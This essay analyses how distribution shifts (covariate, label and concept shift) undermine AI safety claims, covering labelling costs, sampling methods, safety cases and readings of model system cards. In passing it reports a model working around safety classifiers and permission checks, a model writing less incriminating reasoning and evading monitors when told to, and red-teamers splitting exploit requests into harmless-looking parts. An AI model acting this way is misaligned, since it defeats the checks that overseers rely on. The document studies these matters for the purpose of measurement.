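Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this method on 169 pairs of datasets, mostly from different places, in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. The change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. A model trained on Californian incomes lost 10 points when applied to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from P(Y|X). For health insurance data from 2010 and 2017, P(Y|X) accounted for only 13% of a 6-point loss.

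*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, this time in 172 pairs from eight tabular datasets.

Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be less common in language, because the text usually contains most of what someone needs to assign the label. This seems right when a verdict depends only on content, but not when it depends on the user's intent or on a law that has changed. The census results therefore give a developer entering a new country a reason to check for concept shift, but not an estimate of how likely it is.

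### A three-cell audit

A developer with a written standard can separate the causes more directly by having people grade conversations under both the old and the new rules. Suppose the model hasn't changed, but after the launch harmful requests make up 3% of traffic, with the usual split between plain and disguised. Benign questions about doses are still 0.5% of traffic, and 10% of the model's usual answers to them are unsafe under the new country's rules.

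| Conversations | Standard | Unsafe responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Old | 29 |
| Before the launch | New | 79 |
| After the launch | New | 117 |

The first two rows use the same conversations, so the rise of 50 comes entirely from the change in standard. The last two use the same standard, so the further rise of about 38 comes from the change in traffic. If the graders also record which requests were harmful, they will find that the conditional unsafe rate is still 1.9% and the harmful share has tripled, which means the change in traffic is label shift. A conditional rate of 4.6% would have suggested more disguised requests.

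The order of the comparisons can matter, although it doesn't here because the new rules affect 500 requests per 100,000 both before and after the launch. If people in the new country asked about doses twice as often, the new rules would make 100 responses unsafe after the launch instead of 50, and the final rate would be about 167.

Changing the standard first, as in the table, attributes 50 of the rise to the standard and 88 to the traffic. Changing the traffic first attributes 38 to the traffic and 100 to the standard. Both splits are correct, because 50 of the unsafe responses appear only when the standard and the traffic have both changed. To see this, the developer needs a fourth cell, with new conversations graded under the old standard. Cai and colleagues face a similar choice, since they measure one part of the change in inputs with the old labels and the other part with the new ones.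 They admit that this division can be somewhat arbitrary.

### How many labels does it take?

So far the rates in the table have been exact. In practice, unsafe responses are so rare that estimating their rate takes a lot of labels, even if the graders never make a mistake.

Suppose the developer labels a random sample of n responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 50 per 100,000, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 6,000. Zero failures in 6,000 randomly sampled responses therefore support a failure rate below 50 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

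A model that meets the claim will usually fail this test. At the original rate of 29 per 100,000, a sample of 6,000 contains 1.7 unsafe responses on average, and the chance of finding none is about 18%. With a larger sample of about 56,000 labels, the developer can accept up to 19 unsafe responses at the same level of confidence, and a model at 29 per 100,000 passes about 80% of the time.

The test is better at catching a bad model. At a failure rate of 117 per 100,000, the chance of finding no failures in 6,000 responses is about one in 1,000. But the developer would need at least seven failures to show at the same confidence that the claim is false, and would find that many only about 55% of the time.

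Working out how much of the rise each cause produced is even harder with random samples. If people regrade 6,000 random conversations from before the launch, they can expect the new rules to change only three verdicts. If they do find three, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 146 per 100,000 conversations.

However, the developer knows that the new rules concern doses. If people regrade 500 randomly chosen answers about doses and 50 verdicts change, the effect is 50 per 100,000, give or take 13. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the random sample and takes a twelfth of the labels.

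### Sampling by risk category

The same idea can reduce the number of labels needed to measure the overall rate. The developer divides traffic into categories, labels a random sample from each and weights each category's result by its share of traffic. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each category's sample size is proportional to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Small categories with many failures therefore get more labels than their share of traffic alone would give them.

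The filter provides two obvious categories. The table shows the original traffic under the old standard.

| Category | Requests per 100,000 | Unsafe responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,895 | 13.7 | 0.72% |
| Not flagged | 98,105 | 15.3 | 0.016% |

The best plan assigns about 12% of the labels to flagged traffic, which makes up 2% of requests. It needs about a third fewer labels than a random sample to reach the same precision. The reduction isn't larger because more than half of the failures are in unflagged traffic, where they are very hard to find.

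Under the new medical rules, dose questions can be a third category. They account for 50 of the 79 unsafe responses per 100,000, and separating them increases the saving to about 70%. Sampling by category therefore helps most when the developer already knows where the failures are. Liu and colleagues look for such places with a small decision tree, which finds the inputs where predictions based on the old and new data differ most. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, it picked out college-educated people in jobs such as business and education.

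Another method makes failures more common before sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activations towards unsafe responses, then reweights the results to correct for the steering. In its tests on sycophancy and hallucination, the error was much lower than with plain sampling, especially when bad responses were rare. This could reduce the number of samples needed to measure how often a model fails on a given request, but it doesn't show how often people in the new country send that request.

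### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI judge's average verdict with a random sample of human labels, can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) distinguishes gains due to the estimation method from gains due to choosing which items people grade, and a developer can use both approaches.

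The number of human labels needed depends on how often the judge disagrees with the human labelers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000. If 29 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe, the judge and the labelers disagree on about 13 per 100,000, which is fewer than the 29 failures. The developer then needs about 55% fewer human labels than without the judge.

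If the judge instead wrongly flags one safe response in 100, it disagrees with the labels on about 1,000 responses per 100,000. The basic method would then need about 34 times as many labels as ignoring the judge. A tuned version, which gives less weight to a judge that adds noise, avoids this increase but saves only about 2% of the labels.

### When people label only flagged traffic

A developer short of labels may grade only the conversations that the filter flags. In the running example, graders would find 13.7 unsafe responses per 100,000 requests, less than half of the true 29. If the developer reported the failure rate among flagged requests as the overall rate, the figure would be 720 per 100,000, about 25 times the true rate.

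These labels also measure change poorly. Under the new medical rules, 50 more responses per 100,000 become unsafe, but the questions are benign and the filter flags only 1% of these responses. The true rate rises from 29 to 79 per 100,000, while the number of unsafe responses that people find rises only from 13.7 to 14.2. Grading more of the flagged conversations wouldn't help, even if every grader applied the new rules perfectly.

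If disguised requests rise from 10% to 40% of harmful ones, as in the original covariate shift, people find about 26 unsafe responses per 100,000. The true rate is 56, so the claim appears to hold even though it has failed.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, known as selective labels, together with covariate shift. Hospitals, for example, learn the results of medical tests only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. To correct for this, an evaluator gives each labelled case a weight of

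(P_new(x) / P_old(x)) × (1 / probability that someone labelled a case like x).

In experiments with intensive-care records, the more elaborate estimator, which combines these weights with predicted losses, tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

The correction requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. A developer who labels only flagged traffic doesn't meet this requirement, because unflagged requests are never labelled. Labelling a random 2% of unflagged requests as well would fix this, and each failure found among them would count as 50. But at the original failure rate, people would find such a failure only about once in every 330,000 requests, so the developer would need a lot of traffic before the estimate became stable.

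The other conditions are that old and new inputs overlap enough, that P(Y|X) is unchanged, and that the choice of what to label depends only on recorded features. Ulichney and Coston note that the evaluator can't directly test the last two from the data. P(Y|X) would change after a launch under new rules, so those labels would need regrading first. The last condition would fail if people graded only the conversations users complained about, because users are more likely to complain about a bad answer than a good one to the same question.

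Selective labeling can look like concept shift. If a team starts grading conversations that users complained about instead of a random sample, the measured failure rate for the same kind of request will probably rise, even though the model and the grading standard haven't changed. The team therefore needs a record of how it chose the conversations in each round of grading before it compares two rounds.

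## Which safety claims fail without warning, and how can they be written to prevent it?

Whether a safety claim fails without warning depends partly on its wording. In the running example, "fewer than 50 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe" becomes false when the share of harmful requests triples, but "fewer than 2% of harmful requests receive an unsafe response" stays true. A reader can't learn from either claim which changes would make it false.

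Safety engineers address this by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. They divide a broad claim into smaller ones until they can check each against evidence. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive safety requirements for each component of an autonomous vehicle from those for the whole vehicle. The safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the vehicle is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same approach for the most capable AI models, because an explicit argument makes it easier to check whether a risk assessment is comprehensive and valid.

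*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The top-level claim is that the model doesn't raise the risk of such harm above a chosen threshold. Two of the supporting claims are that the test requests are representative of what these novices would ask and that the model behaves in deployment as it does in testing.

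The only evidence offered for the first assumption is expert assessment, which is weak because the experts have to guess what attackers will ask for later. But the assumption is listed separately in the argument, so a reader can challenge it and the developer can revisit it when the traffic changes.

### Five kinds of claim

The table shows how each kind of shift affects five common kinds of safety claim. "Correctable" means the developer can recalculate the figure from old verdicts and unlabelled traffic, if they know which shift has happened. "Silently invalid" means the claim is false even though nothing the developer monitors has changed.

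| Claim | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall unsafe rate | Correctable by reweighting, if the old verdicts cover every kind of request | Correctable from the flag rate | Silently invalid |
| Conditional unsafe rate | Correctable if the developer can count each kind of harmful request | Still holds | Silently invalid if the new standard affects answers to harmful requests |
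| Incidents per day | Fails visibly if someone reports the extra incidents | Fails visibly if someone reports the extra incidents | Silently invalid until people report incidents under the new standard |
| "No worse than the previous model" | Correctable by reweighting both models' verdicts | Still holds for harmful requests alone; correctable for a combined score | Silently invalid if the new standard affects the two models differently |
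| "The model cannot do X" | Still holds if it was true, but a new kind of request may refute it | Still holds | Silently invalid if the meaning of X changes |

A correctable claim still goes wrong if nobody recalculates it, or if two shifts happen at once. In an earlier example, harmful requests became both more common and better disguised, and the unsafe rate rose to 64 per 100,000 while the flag rate stayed at 1.895%.

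The conditional unsafe rate is the most stable of the statistical claims, but it does not cover benign requests. In the running example, a patient who read only that figure would not learn that a tenth of the answers about doses had become dangerous under the new medical guidance.

Daily incidents also rise with traffic. The developer can predict this increase but may not detect incidents caused by misuse. Someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain, so reports have to come from victims or investigators, perhaps months later.

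"The model cannot do X" is a claim about every possible request, so whether it is true doesn't depend on the mix of requests the model receives. If a new phrasing gets the model to do X, the claim was false from the start. This kind of claim is hard to show because no test can try every request.

### Reading a harmless response rate

Anthropic reports a conditional rate in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In tests with harmful requests and no system prompt, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the API, which other companies use to build products on it. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which adds a system prompt that includes safety instructions.

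Anthropic reports that the prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages and that the tests exclude some safeguards used in production. But the headline figure is a single average, and the failure rate varies widely between areas. On the API, it was 0.1% for child safety, 0.7% for suicide and self-harm, and 4.3% for disordered eating. The average across all areas was 5.3%, so some other areas must have rates above that. A developer whose users mostly ask about one of these subjects can't assume that the average applies. The stated margin of 0.73 percentage points doesn't account for a different mix of requests.

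The results don't include the share of real requests that are harmful. If that share were 1%, a failure rate of 5.3% would mean about 53 unsafe responses to harmful requests per 100,000 requests. If it were 0.1%, there would be about 5. Both figures assume that the test prompts resemble real harmful requests.

Anthropic deliberately used a conservative grading standard, which it says lets it see a larger variety of possible failures. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Many of the failing responses actively discouraged drug use. A grader who accepted advice on reducing harm would have passed some of these responses, and readers can't tell from the average how many.

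The figure is also not directly comparable with those for earlier models, because the tests have changed. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, and a commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, reports 99.78% for the model after it. A direct comparison with the latter would suggest that the failure rate had risen 24-fold, from 0.22% to 5.33%. Anthropic warns that even results for the same older model vary between system cards because of routine updates to its evaluations.

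### Comparisons with earlier models

Testing both models on the same requests under the same standard avoids that problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do this. But the result can still depend on the mix of API and chat requests. Fable 5.1 failed more often than Claude Opus 5 on the API (5.33% versus 3.66%) but less often on claude.ai (0.47% versus 1.46%). If more than about 37% of harmful requests came through the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 would fail more often overall. The claim "no worse than Opus 5" could therefore become false if enough customers move from claude.ai to the API.

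Which model does better could also depend on the share of harmful requests. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests, while Opus 5 refused 0.09%. If a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal count equally, Fable 5.1 does better as long as less than about 5% of such requests are harmful, and Opus 5 does better above that. If a harmful answer counts as worse, the break-even point is lower. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

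A developer's choice of test requests can favour the newer model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra claims that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests from production and human red-teaming. OpenAI built its production benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of requests, but mostly on different ones. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 99%, although neither is safer.

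This is an extreme case, and Astra may well be safer than Sol. OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that adapt to each model's answers, which largely avoids the bias, and Astra improved on earlier models in those tests too. But the size of the benchmark improvement doesn't show how much safer the model is in ordinary use.

OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol". These tasks may differ from what customers ask for, and the ratio doesn't show either model's rate. The comparison also depends on the monitor being equally good at catching misaligned behavior in both models.

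OpenAI's own findings cast some doubt on this. The company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean the same amount of misbehaviour. There is no evidence of such a large difference in ordinary tasks, since OpenAI observed evasion largely in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. But readers can't work out the rate of misbehaviour from the number of flags without knowing what share of cases the monitor misses.

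A safety claim based on comparison with an earlier model also depends on the judgement about that model being right. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. On 1 September, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If those incidents also weaken the earlier judgement about Fable 5, they weaken the case for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 hasn't changed.

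### Rare behaviour and missing capabilities

Anthropic found that when its staff used Mythos 5.1, the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks turned off. This happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", but that rate includes completions in which the model met no obstacle to work around. If one completion in 1,000 involved an obstacle, a rate of 0.01% would mean that the model worked around the obstacle in a tenth of those cases. A customer whose tasks run into obstacles more often should expect a higher overall rate, but can't calculate it from the published figure.

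For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic makes a claim of the form "the model cannot do X". It judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which a model would cross if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic thinks the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so its safety claims about known weapons have to rely on safeguards.

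Neither the mix of requests nor the number of people asking affects whether the model has the expertise. But what the threshold means in practice depends on which skills are scarce. If better laboratory tools made part of that expertise unnecessary, the same model might be enough to fill the remaining gap. Records of the model's conversations wouldn't show this, so Anthropic would have to learn about it from experts in the field.

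### Does worst-case testing make the request mix irrelevant?

In worst-case testing, people or programs try as hard as they can to make a model misbehave. There is a good argument that a model that passes needs no assumptions about its traffic. The overall unsafe rate is an average over requests, and an average can't be larger than its largest term:

U = Σ over x of P(x) × u(x) ≤ the largest value of u(x).

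If the model fails at most 0.05% of the time on any request, its overall failure rate is at most 50 per 100,000, regardless of the mix of requests or the share that are harmful.

The inequality is correct, but its premise is very hard to establish. The model in the running example fails on 10% of disguised requests, so the bound is 10,000 per 100,000, far too high to support a claim of "fewer than 50". Testing also finds only the worst request anyone tried, and a worse one may exist.

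A model's worst-case result depends on how long attackers keep trying. OpenAI reports a worst-case success rate for multi-turn attacks, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given limit. In the company's tests of indirect prompt injection, where a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, raising the limit from 100 attempts to 1,000 would raise an attacker's chance of at least one success from 19% to 88%.

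Real attempts aren't independent, but more attempts still give attackers more chances to succeed. One company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1 spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests. After release, far more people can try. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful aims may find and share methods that others then misuse.

Red teams also tend to test for misuse. In the running example, the new medical guidance makes 50 answers unsafe. All 50 are answers to innocent questions, which a test of harmful requests would leave out.

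Even a good estimate of how hard the safeguards are to break doesn't give the expected harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the annual risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success, with f(t) describing how much time people are willing to spend and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, which the developer uses to adjust p(t). The risk that the AI adds is this figure minus the risk without the model, calculated in the same way.

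If there are 200 attempts a year and each has a 0.05% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If attempts rise to 800, the expected number rises to 0.4, even though the safeguards are just as strong and testers would get the same results. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year. A developer can choose a high number to be safe, but that number is still an assumption about the base rate.

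Every result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The testers who spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 reported 11 possible breaches of its cybersecurity safeguards, but Anthropic decided that its policy permitted the requests. In ten cases, the testers had divided an attack into parts that looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or the overall goal. In four of those, a less capable model then helped to assemble a working exploit.

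Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, which is a reasonable argument for not counting these as failures. But if a stricter policy required judging the sequence of requests as a whole, the same transcripts could contain four failures instead of none.

### Writing the conditions into the claim

The developer in the running example could replace "fewer than 50 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe" with a longer claim:

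"From April to June, fewer than 50 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe under version 4 of our policy and the medical guidance of 1 April, as long as at most 1.5% of requests are harmful and at most 15% of those are disguised."

At both limits, the rate is about 45 per 100,000, so the claim narrowly holds. The developer has to set the two limits together because the original claim would hold with a harmful share of 2% or a disguised share of 30%, but would fail with both, at a rate of about 84 per 100,000.

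If traffic goes outside these limits, the claim no longer applies, and anyone who relies on it knows they need a new one. But a developer could add so many conditions that the claim covers almost nothing. Readers also can't check the conditions unless the developer publishes estimates of the harmful and disguised shares.

Each condition needs a *trigger*, an event that makes the developer review the claim.

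| Condition | Possible trigger | What the trigger can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests are at most 1.5% of traffic | The flag rate rises above about 2.3% | Harmful requests that the filter doesn't flag |
| At most 15% of harmful requests are disguised | Testers or a labelled sample reveal that a disguise is spreading | Disguises that nobody has recognised |
| The assessment covered every kind of request | The model gets a new tool, language or market, or many requests resemble none in the assessment | New requests that look like old ones to the monitor |
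| The safety standard is unchanged | A new policy, law or piece of guidance appears | Dangers that nobody has discovered, and changes the developer hasn't heard about |

A trigger is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the problem. Dolin and colleagues propose that, for clinical models, an alarm about the data should lead to a test of whether performance has fallen by more than a preset amount. This prevents a harmless change in traffic from invalidating a good claim, but the performance test needs labels.

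Clymer and colleagues go further and require the developer to act before the claim becomes false. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team working after release, forecasts the risk a month ahead and has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The choice of a month is arbitrary, and the right period depends on how quickly harm could follow. In one simulation, attackers suddenly gain a way around every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so responding within a month would be soon enough.

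The simulation assumes that the new method doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. A widely publicised method could prompt more attempts, leaving less time to respond. Clymer and colleagues also concede that their approach probably wouldn't work for harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests.

### Expiry dates and scheduled audits

Some changes set off no trigger, so a claim also needs an expiry date. OpenAI announced five updates to its *Model Spec* in less than 14 months, about 12 weeks apart on average. At that rate, a claim that lasted a year would typically span four updates. If the claim expired after three months instead, a change at a random time would go undetected for about six or seven weeks on average, provided it was detected at renewal.

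The renewal is useful only if people grade current traffic under the current standard. If the developer only reruns the old test with the old grader, the claim gets a new date but keeps an outdated figure. A scheduled labelled audit solves this, although a claim as strict as the one in the running example can require tens of thousands of labels.

An audit that reports separate results for each risk category needs more labelled examples. Priye and colleagues calculate that with 50 categories and a true error rate of 5%, it would need 450 per category, or 22,500 in total, whereas a single overall guarantee would need only 179. These guarantees apply only to the distribution that the examples came from, so an audit of traffic from January to March supports a claim about April only if April's traffic is similar.

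An audit also can't find a problem that the graders don't know about. If a dose is dangerous but no doctor has discovered this yet, the graders will pass every answer that recommends it.

### What developers do now

Developers already use parts of this approach. OpenAI continues to monitor its safety categories after a launch, and its system card for Astra has a dated change log. Within four weeks of release, OpenAI had corrected scores from a misconfigured health benchmark and added Astra's results on updated alignment tests. Anthropic lowered its confidence about alignment risk after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, which is how a trigger should work. When Anthropic changed the tasks and grader in one of its automated attack tests, it reran the test on three earlier models so that it could compare them all by the same standard.

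But neither company gives an expiry date for the figures discussed above, or a range of harmful shares within which they hold. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which comes closest to the full approach, is for a hypothetical developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that still need research.

Monitoring plans are also rare in medicine, where regulators expect them. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

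False alarms may be one reason for developers to hesitate. Clymer and colleagues warn that if every assumption in a safety case is pessimistic, the evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. In the running example, a harmless rise in the filter's false positive rate from 1% to 2.4% would push the flag rate to about 3.3%, well past the 2.3% trigger, with no increase in harmful requests. The developer would have to review a claim that was still true, and could find that out only by labelling some of the new traffic.
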